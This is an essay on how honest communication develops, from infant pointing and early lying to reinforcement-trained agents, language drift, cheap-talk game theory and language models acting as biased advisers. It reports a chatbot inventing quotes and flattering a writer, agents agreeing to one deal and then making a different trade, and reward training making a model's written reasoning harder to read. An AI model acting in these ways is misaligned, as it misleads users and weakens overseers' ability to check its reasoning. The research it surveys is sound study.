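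All this depends on *shared intentionality*, a capacity that Blythe and Fisch assumed in their model. Tomasello and colleagues say it includes both the ability and the desire to cooperate, and that its parts combine at around 12 to 14 months. Infants can extend an index finger at 3 months, and they already want adults to fetch things and share emotions with them, but they don't yet point to communicate. Tomasello and colleagues think this is because infants that young lack the necessary understanding of other people's attention and intentions.

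### How infants read other people's gestures

The hiding game tests whether infants look for the reason behind a gesture. In *One-year-olds comprehend the communicative intentions behind gestures in a hiding game* (Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2005), an adult played the game with 60 children aged 14, 18 or 24 months. The adult hid a toy in one of two containers, then pointed or gazed meaningfully at the right one. Following the gesture led the children only to a closed container, so they also had to infer that the adult was telling them where the toy was. Even the 14-month-olds made this inference.

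In a control condition, the adult's hand had the same pointing shape and was aimed at the right bucket, but she was absorbed in examining her wrist. The infants didn't find the toy. An infant who went wherever fingers point would have found it in both conditions, so these infants used the gesture only when the adult made it for them.

Other experiments that Tomasello and colleagues review show infants using common ground to interpret ambiguous gestures. Liebal and colleagues had 18-month-olds tidy toys into a basket with an adult. When she pointed at one more toy, they put it in the basket. If they had been stacking rings with her instead, they responded to the same gesture by bringing the toy over to stack. If a second adult who hadn't been there for the tidying pointed at the toy, infants didn't put it away. The infants knew the same things about the toy and the basket whoever pointed,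 so their response must have depended on what they had done with that person.

Tomasello and Haberl found a similar ability at 12 months. Each infant played with two objects alongside an adult, and with a third while she was out of the room. When she came back, she looked excitedly towards all three and asked the infant to give her "that". Infants gave her the object that was new to her.

### Rich and lean readings of pointing

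These experiments concern infants as receivers of signals. When infants send signals themselves, they might still be doing something simpler. On a *rich* reading, an infant who points wants to influence what another person attends to, knows or feels. On a *lean* reading, she only wants to change what that person does.

Luigia Camaioni, one of Bates's co-authors, proposed a partly lean account. She held that imperative pointing comes first and requires an infant to understand an adult only as something that makes things happen, while declarative pointing comes later and requires an understanding of attention. Chris Moore and colleagues went further and argued that even early declarative points are bids for the adult's attention and positive emotion towards the infant. On their view, pointing is rewarded by the adult's reaction to the infant, whatever the infant points at. As evidence, they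 noted that infants sometimes point at things an adult is already looking at, when they can't be trying to direct the adult's attention to something new.

Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2004), in *Twelve-month-olds point to share attention and interest*, tested this by varying the reward. Interesting things, such as puppets, appeared at a distance, and when an infant pointed the adult reacted in one of four ways:

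1. The adult responded warmly to the infant but ignored the puppet, which is what infants should want if Moore is right.
2. The adult looked at the puppet but ignored the infant.
3. The adult did nothing.
4. The adult looked back and forth between the puppet and the infant with obvious pleasure.

Infants typically made one long point when the adult shared their interest, and they kept pointing on later trials. With the other reactions, they tended to repeat the gesture within a trial, as if trying again, and they pointed less as the trials went on. Friendly attention therefore wasn't enough for them. A defender of the lean reading could reply that infants have learned that when they point, an adult usually looks at the thing and then smiles at them, and that they persist when this doesn't happen.

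A follow-up by the same group makes this reply harder to defend. The adult looked back and forth with the same pleasure as before, but sometimes at a different object near the one the infant meant. Infants then pointed again at the object they had meant. In another version, the adult found the right object but reacted with a bored "Uh". Infants didn't keep pointing, and they pointed less for that adult on later trials. The infants seem to have wanted the adult both to see the particular object and to like it.

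*Pointing out new news, old news, and absent referents at 12 months of age*, by Liszkowski, Carpenter and Tomasello (2007), reports that after an interesting target disappeared, most infants pointed to where it had been, especially if the adult hadn't seen it. An infant who only wanted the adult to turn towards a visible object would have had no reason to do this. Moore observed that infants point at things adults can already see. Tomasello and colleagues suggest that these infants want the adult to know that they want to communicate about the thing.

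The informing motive matters most for honesty, because an infant who informs gives someone else a useful fact. In *12- and 18-month-olds point to provide information for others* (Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues, 2006), infants watched an adult lose track of an object and then search for it. They pointed to that object more often than to a similarly misplaced object the adult didn't need. They didn't whine or reach for it, so they apparently didn't want it themselves, and they showed no sign of wanting to share excitement about it.

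These infants might still have been pointing at whatever the adult had recently been using, without considering what she knew. Liszkowski, Carpenter and Tomasello (2008), in *Twelve-month-olds communicate helpfully and appropriately for knowledgeable and ignorant partners*, therefore compared how often infants pointed to an object whose location the adult knew and to one that had fallen while she wasn't looking. Infants pointed more often to the second. This result is the hardest of these to explain by habit alone, because the infants' pointing depended on what the adult had seen.

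The evidence on requests is weaker. Shwe and Markman found that when an adult misunderstood a child's request but handed over the right object by luck, the child still corrected the misunderstanding, which a child who wanted only the object would have had no reason to do. But these children were 30 months old, and Tomasello and colleagues say it isn't clear what evidence would show that a one-year-old's request is an appeal to someone's willingness to help. Camaioni may well be right about many early requests.

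Later work has supported the claim that infants can inform others but raised doubts about how often they do. *Twelve-month-olds' comprehension and production of pointing* describes a hiding game in which 12-month-olds mostly understood an adult's informative point, and many pointed to the toy's location when the roles were reversed. The infants who understood the gesture were mostly the same ones who produced it. Karadağ and colleagues coded an hour of ordinary home life for each of 47 toddlers aged 13, 18 or 23 months. Of the exchanges that the toddlers began with a gesture, 49.9% expressed interest or emotion, 40% were requests, 8.3% sought information or help, and only 1.7% gave information.

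In an earlier study of Turkish 18-month-olds at home, less than 0.5% of the exchanges they began were informative. Guevara and colleagues, who observed nursery classrooms, saw informative pointing from 10 to 12 months, but it made up only 2.7% of gestures. These figures suggest that infants communicate mostly to get things and to share interest, and rarely to inform. They don't contradict the laboratory results, since parents may seldom lose something in front of a toddler who can see where it is.

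### Great apes

Wild apes don't point for one another, apart from one possible reported incident. In captivity, about 60 to 70% of chimpanzees point towards food they can't reach so that a human will fetch it. They do this without training, and only when a human is present. According to Tomasello and colleagues, chimpanzees point to the food they like best and keep pointing if they get something worse. Some apes also request food indirectly, by pointing out a hidden tool that a human needs to get it for them.

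In the studies that Tomasello and colleagues reviewed, apes never pointed just to share interest or to tell someone a useful fact. Apes can still point flexibly and persistently to request things without either of those motives, so requests are a poor test of the rich reading. Children with autism also point to request things but not to share interest in them, which again suggests that the motives are separable.

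Apes also usually fail a version of the hiding game. They follow a human's point to the right bucket but don't infer that it contains food. Hare and Tomasello then had a human reach for the bucket as if trying and failing to get the food for herself. The same chimpanzees now chose correctly, although she extended her arm in much the same way. They could infer what a competitor wanted, but not that someone was trying to help them. Tomasello and colleagues conclude that apes, unlike infants, don't assume that their partner in the game is cooperative.

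Experience may explain part of the difference. Apes that have spent a lot of time with humans do somewhat better, and infants grow up among adults who point things out to them every day. Domestic dogs also do reasonably well in the hiding game, although Tomasello and colleagues suggest that dogs may take pointing as an order to go somewhere. So a correct choice doesn't by itself show that an animal understands that the person is trying to inform it.

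David Leavens, who has documented much of this pointing in chimpanzees, also objects to the term "declarative-expressive" pointing. Researchers often treat such pointing as a sign of advanced cognition, but in most other sciences "expressive" describes the most primitive kinds of communication. He proposes "declarative-ostensive" instead.

### Hidden intentions and early lies

Most of the evidence so far concerns what infants refer to and why. It is less clear whether a one-year-old has a full communicative intention. Tomasello and colleagues credit infants in their second year with a simple version of one, because these infants make sure they have an adult's attention and can tell whether a gesture is meant for them.

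A better test is whether someone can hide the intention. A guest who thinks it rude to ask for more wine may leave his empty glass in view, like the drinker in the bar, but hope the host won't realise he did it on purpose. This is called *hidden authorship*. One- and two-year-olds don't seem to do it, and Tomasello and colleagues suppose it begins around three or four.

A receiver can also hide that they noticed a message. In Donnellan's doctoral thesis, caregivers reported that toddlers as young as 18 months did this with requests, but he couldn't demonstrate it experimentally. In another experiment, toddlers watched someone either miss or ignore another person's request, and their responses gave no sign that they distinguished the two. This fits the view that children take longer to understand communicative intentions than to understand what a pointing gesture refers to.

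A liar can be open about trying to tell someone something and only has to hide that she doesn't believe it, so lying doesn't require hidden authorship. Evans and Lee (2013), in *Emergence of Lying in Very Young Children*, asked 65 two- and three-year-olds not to peek at a toy while the experimenter wasn't looking. About 80% peeked. Most of the two-year-olds who peeked admitted it, and denials became more common with age. But most of the children who lied gave themselves away when the experimenter asked what the toy was.

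The rich and lean readings also apply to these denials. A child who says "no" may be trying to make the experimenter believe something false, or may only have learned that "no" avoids trouble. Her failure to feign ignorance of the toy shows that she isn't yet keeping track of everything the experimenter would have to believe for her denial to be convincing, but she may still be thinking about some of the experimenter's beliefs.

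Children also have to learn when to doubt what other people tell them. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues give that name to the mental abilities that protect people from being misinformed, by mistake or on purpose. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that these abilities develop at different ages. Three-year-olds already preferred to believe a kind informant over a mean one, which is a crude defence because a friendly person can be wrong or dishonest. Children did not understand that what a known liar told them was false until they were about four. In these studies, then, children were starting to lie before they could reliably handle other people's lies.

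### Whether cooperation comes first

According to Tomasello and colleagues, infants help and share from their earliest communicative pointing, and the more complex skills of concealment come later. The order of these behaviours has reasonable support. Twelve-month-olds point to inform, while clear lies appear in the third year and become more common after that. But the comparison is uneven because psychologists can detect informing from a gesture but usually study lying by asking questions. If a one-year-old occasionally misled someone with a look or a gesture, psychologists using these methods would probably miss it.

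A lie works only if listeners usually believe what they hear, so a community needs mostly reliable signals before anyone can benefit from lying. This does not show that each child must be cooperative before she can deceive. An infant is born into a community that already has such signals, so in principle she could learn to exploit other people's trust without first wanting to help them.

The experiments also leave open how robust early honesty is. An infant who points out a lost object has nothing to gain from pointing somewhere else, so she is in the same position as the players in Lewis's game. Her pointing is accurate and the adult can rely on it, but this doesn't show that she would still point to the right place if she wanted to keep the object. To test that, an experimenter would need infants who can mislead and have a reason to. Older children who are asked whether they peeked at a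 toy meet both conditions, and many of them lie.

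## Whether trained agents pass through comparable stages

Infants want things from other people and share attention with them for months before they say their first words. A language model learns words first, because developers train it to predict the next word in a very large collection of human text before they reward it for the effects of what it writes.

By then the model has learned a lot about how people use words. Stone and Stojnić give the example of "racket", which can mean a noise or a piece of sports equipment. A model represents each occurrence of a word as a long list of numbers. Early in training, the lists for different occurrences of "racket" differ only by chance. Learning to predict the neighbouring words gradually separates the lists for occurrences near "tennis" and "serve" from those near "din" and "banging", until the model in effect has two words. A child can often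 learn a word from a few encounters with someone who is attending to the same thing. The model needs far more examples, but it learns a usable distinction without sharing attention with anyone.

If it matters that infants learn gestures before words, a model that learns words first should have trouble using a gesture or a hint in an unfamiliar situation, because it has never learned to look for the reason behind one. Its words should also lose their meaning easily when a later reward doesn't depend on that meaning. The order would matter less if such a model passed the tests that infants pass and kept using its words as people do, or if machines that learned in the infant's order did no better. Infants might also start with gestures because speech is harder to produce, in which case a machine wouldn't need to follow the same order.

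### An infant's tasks for machines

*The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) turns experiments from developmental psychology into small computer games. In most of them, an agent on a grid has to find a hidden apple with the help of a scripted character. The agent learns by reinforcement and gets a reward for eating the apple.

The pointing task is modelled on the hiding game in which 14-month-olds used an adult's gesture to find a toy. During training, the character pointed to the correct one of two boxes, levers or other objects. The agent also practised opening a single door with no one else there. The test combined the two by having the character point to one of two doors. The agent succeeded 95.2% of the time with the familiar objects but only 45.2% with the doors, about the same as guessing. Agents given spoken hints instead of gestures failed in the same way.

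In the joint attention task, the character gave useful hints only after the agent had made contact with it, and random hints otherwise. The agent didn't distinguish between the two kinds of hint well enough to solve the task. Infants make a similar distinction when they ignore a pointing hand because the person is busy examining her wrist.

Another game tested whether agents learn about a partner's job while doing their own. One player pushes a marble across the room, and the other then pushes it to a machine that produces apples. Agents that had learned the second job with a partner took slightly longer to learn the first job than agents that had practised the second job alone. Kovač and colleagues suspect that the agents trained with a partner had learned to wait, which is wrong in the other role. In the experiment that inspired this game, playing one role helped children learn the other.

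These agents started with neither an infant's motives nor a language model's vocabulary, so their failures are little evidence about whether motives or vocabulary should come first. They do show that an agent can master an infant's tasks without learning what an infant learns from them, because the agent only needed a rule that produced apples in the situations it had met.

An experiment on *scaffolding*, in which a teacher gives a learner help and gradually withdraws it, comes closer to testing the order of learning. In the hardest version of the apple game, the agent had to make eye contact, say "Help, please" and then follow hints such as "Warm" and "Cold". Agents trained only on this version didn't solve it, whereas agents that had also practised easier versions did. But the easier versions weren't necessary, because Kovač and colleagues also got an agent to solve the hard version directly,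 with a success rate of 97.9%, by adding a bonus for encountering varied observations.

They also gave simplified text versions of the games to six language models. In one game, the character named the colour of the box that held the apple. After five worked examples, OpenAI's GPT-4 found the apple in 75% of 20 trials, and none of the other models exceeded 25%. When the examples of following a hint involved objects other than boxes, GPT-4's success rate fell to 55%, close to guessing. This is weak evidence that learning words first is a handicap, because the drop from 15 successes to 11 could easily be chance and developers have since released far more capable models.

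Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, propose building the whole sequence into robots that start with a few innate abilities and learn the rest by interacting with objects and people. The robots would first learn to perceive and handle objects, then to plan, explore, imitate and play, and finally to communicate. Stefik and Price argue that models trained on web text lack information about where a claim came from and whether to trust it, whereas children learn from dealing with other people that not everything they hear is true.

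Researchers who build developmental systems acknowledge that their systems haven't surpassed children younger than toddlers, and that gaps remain in nonverbal communication, speech, reading and writing. The approach therefore lacks the stages needed to test whether learning skills in the order infants do makes agents better communicators.

### How words drift under reward

There is better evidence on whether words keep their meaning under reward. In *language drift*, agents that start with human language keep succeeding at a task while their messages move away from ordinary usage. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) describes the typical set-up, which has the same two steps as the training of a chatbot. The agents first learn to predict words in human text, then learn to raise their task score by talking to each other.

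*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured drift with two translation programs. The first translated French into English, and the second translated that English into German. The first program's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, which did not require the message between them to be English.

Lee and colleagues scored both steps with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation's wording matches that of a human translation. The programs had first learned from translated talks and then trained together on image captions.

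| Training on the captions | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second program only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both programs, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, plus a reward for plausible English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, plus rewards for plausible English and for matching the picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the task reward alone, the German score rose by about 8 points, while the English score fell by more than half. Training only the second program raised the German score by 6 points, so most of the improvement didn't require any drift.

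The drifted messages are still honest signals for the second program, because they vary with the French sentence in the way that program has learned to rely on. But whether a person reading the English understands it has no effect on the reward. So even a reward that depends on the state preserves a message's meaning only for the receiver whose response affects the reward.

Of the two remedies in the table, the reward for plausible English makes messages read like English but doesn't preserve what the words mean. It came from a separate language model that scored how likely each message was as English text. Lee and colleagues give the example of a sender that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". With no constraint, it might send "floopy globber". With only the reward for plausible English, it could send "democracy is a political system", as long as the receiver had learned what that stood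 for. Rewarding the message for matching a picture of the animals ties the words back to what they describe. When both programs trained together, combining the picture reward with a language model trained on image captions gave the best English score, 26.24, which was slightly below their starting score.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, collect examples of three kinds of drift:

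- In *structural drift*, the grammar wears away, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?".
- In *semantic drift*, words change meaning, as when an agent uses "an old teaching" for an old man.
- In *functional drift*, the words no longer predict what the agent does, as when it agrees to one deal and then makes a different trade.

Functional drift looks most like dishonesty, but it can arise without any attempt to mislead, because rewarding agents for a trade may do nothing to make them trade as agreed.

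One remedy is to make each agent talk to many partners, so that no pair can develop a private code. Another, supervised self-play, keeps mixing the original human examples into the training. It works well, but it depends on how good and how relevant those examples are. Lu and colleagues instead repeat the following cycle:

1. Copy the current agent, the "student", to make a "teacher".
2. Train the teacher briefly on the task reward.
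3. Have the teacher produce new messages.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages for a limited number of steps.

The student doesn't have time to memorise everything, so it mostly picks up regular patterns and misses the teacher's odd habits.

Lu and colleagues tested this in a version of Lewis's game with 3,125 objects. Each object had five properties with five possible values, and a fixed language had one word for each value. After learning from examples, the sender used the right word about 65% of the time. Training on the task reward, with or without supervised self-play, improved the sender's choice of words and the receiver's success, but success improved more, so the receiver must have been recovering some properties from the wrong words. The student-teacher cycle did better on both measures. Agents that started with no language almost never used the right words.

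An agent that starts with human language can therefore keep at least part of it through later reward training. How much it keeps depends on what else the training rewards, so these experiments don't show that an agent needs an infant's early motives to keep its words stable.

### Whether written reasoning stays readable

Many current language models write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. People can read it to check how a model reached its answer or to spot a dangerous plan. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the final answer, such as mathematics problems, without rewarding or penalising the working.

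Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask whether this kind of training lets a model's reasoning drift away from human language. They quote reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, found by the testing organisation METR, that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". They also cite Jose (2025), who found that removing illegible passages from models' reasoning made them perform considerably worse. Text that people can't read may therefore still be useful to the model that wrote it.

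For a question x with the right answer y, the expected reward is

Σ_z π(z | x) π(y | x, z),

where z is the working and π gives the model's probabilities. The sum runs over every possible z, and nothing in it favours working that people can follow. Sullivan and Koller define drift as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from human language, a measure that grows as the model gives less probability to things people would write. They prove that training on answers alone puts no upper limit on drift, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed set of worked solutions does. This result is about what each method permits. As they say themselves, a particular model could drift more under imitation.

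They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach, and they conclude that readable reasoning may reduce performance. The proof doesn't quite establish this, because their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Wrong answers have some probability in human language, so a model that wrote clear English and was never wrong would count as having drifted infinitely far. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people can't solve, human-like reasoning would lead to wrong answers, so a model that kept that reasoning and got the answers right must have changed what the words mean. But a model could instead find better reasoning and explain it in plain English.

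Experiments have produced mixed results. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, rewarding good English also improved the German. Sullivan and Koller report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers found that discouraging the model from mixing English and Chinese made its reasoning more readable but reduced its performance.

Sullivan and Koller also measured readability in three small models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They trained each model on school mathematics problems, five times by reinforcement and five times by imitation. They then cut off the working at ten different points and asked three other models to guess the trained model's final answer from the partial working, without showing them the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

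Llama scored −0.24, Gemma −0.17 and Qwen 0.02 on a summary measure of how easy their working was to follow. A negative score means that reinforcement made the working harder to follow than imitation did. The pattern held among versions with similar accuracy. In one example, a Llama model trained with reinforcement confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

They argue that reasoning drifts when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems. Qwen could already solve many of these problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. This explanation fits the results, but it rests on comparing one model with two others that may differ from it in many ways.

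Reinforced copies of the same Llama or Gemma model also had more trouble following one another's reasoning than copies trained by imitation did. The reinforced copies seem to have diverged, as one would expect if many different codes earn the same reward. Models with the same training may therefore interpret each other's reasoning poorly.

The experiment used only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and one set of problems, and the readers were small models rather than people. The drift was also much milder than in the GPT-5 passage. The experiment supports the claim that rewarding answers alone can make reasoning harder to read, but it can't show how far this goes in the largest models.

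### Meaning without communicative intentions

An infant's pointing can fail to convey what she has in mind, but it is less clear whether a chatbot has anything in mind to convey. The argument that a chatbot's words are meaningless starts from Grice's view that meaning depends on a speaker's intentions. Later philosophers applied this view to individual words. David Kaplan held that whether a speaker has used the word "racket" for a noise or the one for sports equipment depends on which word the speaker intends to repeat. On this view, text produced without intentions might not even contain words.

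Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots probably lack the necessary intentions. A person who intends something commits herself to it and stops considering some alternatives. A chatbot's training optimises scores for texts, which needn't produce such a commitment, and the scores reflect what raters preferred in general, not what the current user believes. The designers' intentions can't substitute for the chatbot's own, as they can for an automatic sign at a railway station, because no designer decided what a particular chatbot sentence should convey.

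Stone and Stojnić defend the meaning of chatbot text by arguing that the meaning of people's words doesn't depend on intentions either. Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. Her sentence is false, and she would lose the point in a quiz. She didn't intend to use the word "rats", yet she used it with its ordinary meaning. They conclude that a word gets its identity from the process that selects it and from a causal history that links it to earlier uses. A chatbot's use of "racket" has both, since the model learned the word from text that people wrote.

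Other defenders make stronger claims about the chatbot. As Stone and Stojnić describe their views, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with beliefs and desires, while Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue for treating it as a member of the community whose conventions give words their reference. Stone and Stojnić think the conventions are enough, even if the chatbot isn't a member of the community. They compare it to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though it doesn't intend to follow the rules.

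Words like "she" and "that" are harder for this account, because their reference changes with the occasion and many philosophers think the speaker's intention determines it. Stone and Stojnić answer that linguistic rules determine the reference of these words too. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". People find this odd because the sentence's structure makes "her" refer to Reagan, even though Thatcher would make better sense. The example shows that rules can override a sensible guess about what a speaker intends, but not that they settle every case.

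Language drift complicates the appeal to convention. When one agent uses "an old teaching" for an old man and its partner understands, the message is false by English convention but true by the convention the two agents share. Stone and Stojnić allow that a familiar form can become a new word with its own meaning, so they could accept either description. Honesty depends on which convention the person relying on the message is using.

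Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation in which ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it had read "every word" of her essays and quoted lines that weren't in them. They argue that calling this a fabrication assumes that ChatGPT's sentences mean something. Someone who denies that can still say that readers would take the sentences to mean something false. Under either description, we can ask whether a signal is honest, because that depends on how the receiver takes it.

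Whether a chatbot can lie does depend on the dispute, because on the usual definition a liar intends someone to believe what she says. Whether it can be sincere about matters of taste also depends on the dispute. ChatGPT called one of Guinzburg's essays "stunning", a word that normally expresses the speaker's own judgement. Fact-checkers would treat the remark as an opinion and not check it. Stone and Stojnić think that an honest chatbot should avoid such remarks, because it has no aesthetic judgements to share. They add that such flattery would be manipulative even from a chatbot that did admire the essay, because it encourages people to overestimate the product and use it compulsively.

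## How much a sender reveals when talk is free and interests differ

In Lewis's game the sender never has a reason to mislead the receiver, but a shop assistant on commission does, because he wants the buyer to take ordinary jackets as well as waterproof ones. If a signal means whatever it correlates with, though, it is hard to see how he could say anything false. We need to settle that before asking how much the buyer can learn from him.

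### How a signal can be false

Suppose that 30 out of a hundred jackets are waterproof. The assistant says "It's waterproof" about all 30 of them and about 14 of the other 70. A jacket he calls waterproof then has a 30/44 chance of being waterproof, or about 68%. If his statement means only how it changes the probabilities, it means "68% likely to be waterproof", which is correct every time he says it, including the 14 times when the jacket leaks.

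The buyer also benefits from listening. If she buys every jacket he calls waterproof, she is right 86 times out of 100, compared with 70 if she never buys. His 14 lies work because they are mixed in with 30 true statements. If he lied about more than 30 of the ordinary jackets, she would do better never to buy. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an online essay that draws on Skyrms's work, compares a lie to a hole, which can exist only in some surrounding material.

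The essay tries out a definition of deception, in the spirit of Skyrms's account, that doesn't mention intentions. A signal is deceptive if it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state and the sender benefits. Any reward that makes the behaviour more frequent counts as a benefit. The assistant's lies fit this definition because each one lowers the buyer's probability that an ordinary jacket is ordinary from 70% to 32%, and the assistant makes a sale.

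With more than two states, the definition can exclude signals that seem deceptive. The essay's example is a firefly exploring a new area, which contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. Mates flash a signal, and predators evolve to imitate it. At first, the firefly takes every flash as a sure sign of a mate, so the imitation is deceptive. But suppose fireflies adapt to the true odds, so that they take a flash to mean a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A predator's flash then raises the firefly's estimate of the chance of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3, which is more accurate because a predator is there. By the definition, the flash is no longer deceptive, although predators still use it to catch fireflies.

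The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter J. Lewis, whom the essay quotes, accept this conclusion. They agree that the predator's flash seems deceptive but deny that it is. Cailin O'Connor suggests instead that people's judgements of what is deceptive may not rest on a single concept.

Some commenters on the essay think the definition uses the wrong probability. The flash also raises the firefly's probability for a mate from 1/3 to 2/3, which draws it closer. One commenter imagines someone searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses tell her the truth, and the rest name the opposite direction. If the object is in the north and a hostile witness says "south", her probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so her belief about the true state becomes more accurate. But her probability for south rises to 2/3, so she walks the wrong way.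 This objection seems right, since a sender gains from a lie only through what the receiver does.

Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett solve the puzzle differently. According to the essay, they take a signal's meaning from the part of the game where sender and receiver share an interest. Two potential mates both gain from meeting, so the flash means "mate here", and it is false when a predator sends it. The assistant and the buyer both want a sale when a jacket is waterproof, so "It's waterproof" gets its meaning from those sales and is false when said of an ordinary jacket. This resembles the functional content that Shea and colleagues ascribe to alarm calls, which can also be false.

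Their solution works well when interests coincide in some states and conflict in others. But interests often differ slightly in every state. For example, an assistant might always want the buyer to think a little better of a jacket than she should.

### What a biased sender can credibly say

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this situation in 1982. Suppose that a jacket's waterproofing is a number ω between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The assistant sees ω and says something about it, and the buyer then settles on her own rating, a. Their payoffs are

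buyer: −(a − ω)²

assistant: −(a − ω − b)²

She wants her rating to match the jacket, and he wants it to be higher by an amount b, called the bias. Talk is still free, so what he says affects the payoffs only through her rating.

He can tell her the number if b is 0, but full honesty isn't an equilibrium if b is greater than 0. If b is 0.12 and she believes whatever number he gives, he does best to report a jacket of 0.50 as 0.62. If she learns to subtract 0.12, he does best to add 0.24, and he always wants to add 0.12 more than she subtracts. The same problem arises with any code that lets her work out the exact value, because he would gain by using the message for a slightly better jacket.

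The other extreme is pooling, which economists call *babbling* in this model. The buyer always chooses 0.5. Babbling is an equilibrium at every level of bias, even zero, because neither side gains by being the first to speak informatively or to listen.

There can also be equilibria between these extremes, in which the assistant reveals only which interval ω falls in. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation. The N intervals have boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂, …, t_N = 1.

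1. All values within an interval are equally likely, so the buyer's best rating is the midpoint: aⱼ = (tⱼ₋₁ + tⱼ)/2.
2. If a jacket lies exactly on the boundary tⱼ, the assistant must be indifferent between the messages for the two intervals. If he preferred the upper one, he would also use it for jackets just below the boundary. His ideal rating, tⱼ + b, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints: tⱼ + b = (aⱼ + aⱼ₊₁)/2.
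3. Substituting the midpoints gives tⱼ + b = (tⱼ₋₁ + 2tⱼ + tⱼ₊₁)/4, which rearranges to tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1). This sum must equal 1, so

ℓ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N.

A length must be positive, which requires N(N − 1) < 1/(2b). The largest such N is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

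For b = 0.12, 1/(2b) is about 4.17. Two intervals are possible because 2 × 1 = 2 is below 4.17, and three aren't because 3 × 2 = 6 is above it. The intervals have lengths 0.26 and 0.74, so the assistant in effect says "poor" or "good", and the buyer chooses a rating of 0.13 or 0.63. For a jacket of quality exactly 0.26, the assistant's ideal rating is 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both ratings, so he is indifferent between the two messages.

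For b = 0.08, 1/(2b) is 6.25, so there can be up to three intervals. With three, their lengths are 0.013, 0.333 and 0.653, and the buyer's ratings are 0.007, 0.180 and 0.673. Smaller biases allow more intervals, up to four at b = 0.04 and seven at b = 0.01. Once b reaches 0.25, even two intervals are impossible, so only babbling is left.

The low intervals are shorter because the assistant wants the buyer to think better of every jacket. She can infer a jacket's quality fairly precisely from his criticism, but only roughly from his praise. She can learn from him only because he wants better jackets to get higher ratings. If he wanted the highest possible rating for every jacket, he would always send whichever message produced it.

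These interval messages are honest signals, because the sender uses "good" for exactly the jackets the receiver thinks it covers. In this model's equilibrium, conflicting interests make the sender vague, but he doesn't lie.

The vagueness hurts both of them. With b = 0.12 and two intervals, the buyer's average squared error is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035, compared with 0.083 under babbling and zero under full honesty. His average loss is always hers plus b², because her ratings are correct on average whatever code they use. He loses 0.050 with two intervals but would lose only 0.014 if she knew the exact value of every jacket. He would be better off if he could commit to full honesty, but he can't, because false statements carry no penalty and he would gain by overstating each jacket's value.

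### Learners with no language

Crawford and Sobel assumed rational players who know the game. Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, asked whether simple reinforcement learners would reach the same outcome. Their version of the game has six states evenly spaced from 0 to 1, six messages and eleven possible actions.

The sender estimates the payoff of each message in each state, and the receiver estimates the payoff of each action after each message. After every round, both move the relevant estimate a tenth of the way towards the payoff they just received. They mostly choose the option with the highest estimate but sometimes try others, less often over time. Unlike the basic urn rule, this rule lets a bad result count against a choice. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. The learners' behaviour typically stabilised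 in less than a million rounds.

In most simulations the agents reached an equilibrium, and it nearly always divided the states into groups of neighbouring states, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. When they did not reach one, a player could have gained very little by changing its behaviour. The sender's messages carried less information as the difference between the players' interests increased.

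With only six states, full honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1. For example, a sender who wants the receiver's action to be 0.08 higher than is best for the receiver does worse by claiming the next state up, which would raise the action by 0.2. But the learners used a fully informative code only when the bias was close to zero. Between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium in this version. More exploration brought the learners closer to the best equilibrium. The main results also held with other numbers of states, other payoff functions and states that weren't equally likely.

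So partial honesty can emerge between parties whose interests partly conflict, even without rationality or a prior language. But these learners did not remember their partner's past behaviour, so they could not punish a sender who had misled them or reward one who hadn't. Condorelli and Furlan interpret the results as a model of a large population of strangers.

The learners differ somewhat from people, who usually reveal more in laboratory versions of the game than even the most informative equilibrium would allow. According to the review in Lorè, Zhu and Heydari's *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), receivers also sometimes rely too much on biased messages and sometimes discount them too heavily.

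### Language models as biased advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the sender's position. The prompt gave the bias, the sender's payoff rule and the state to six decimal places, and asked for one short message to the receiver. One version of the prompt was neutral, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third said that accurate and honest communication was important.

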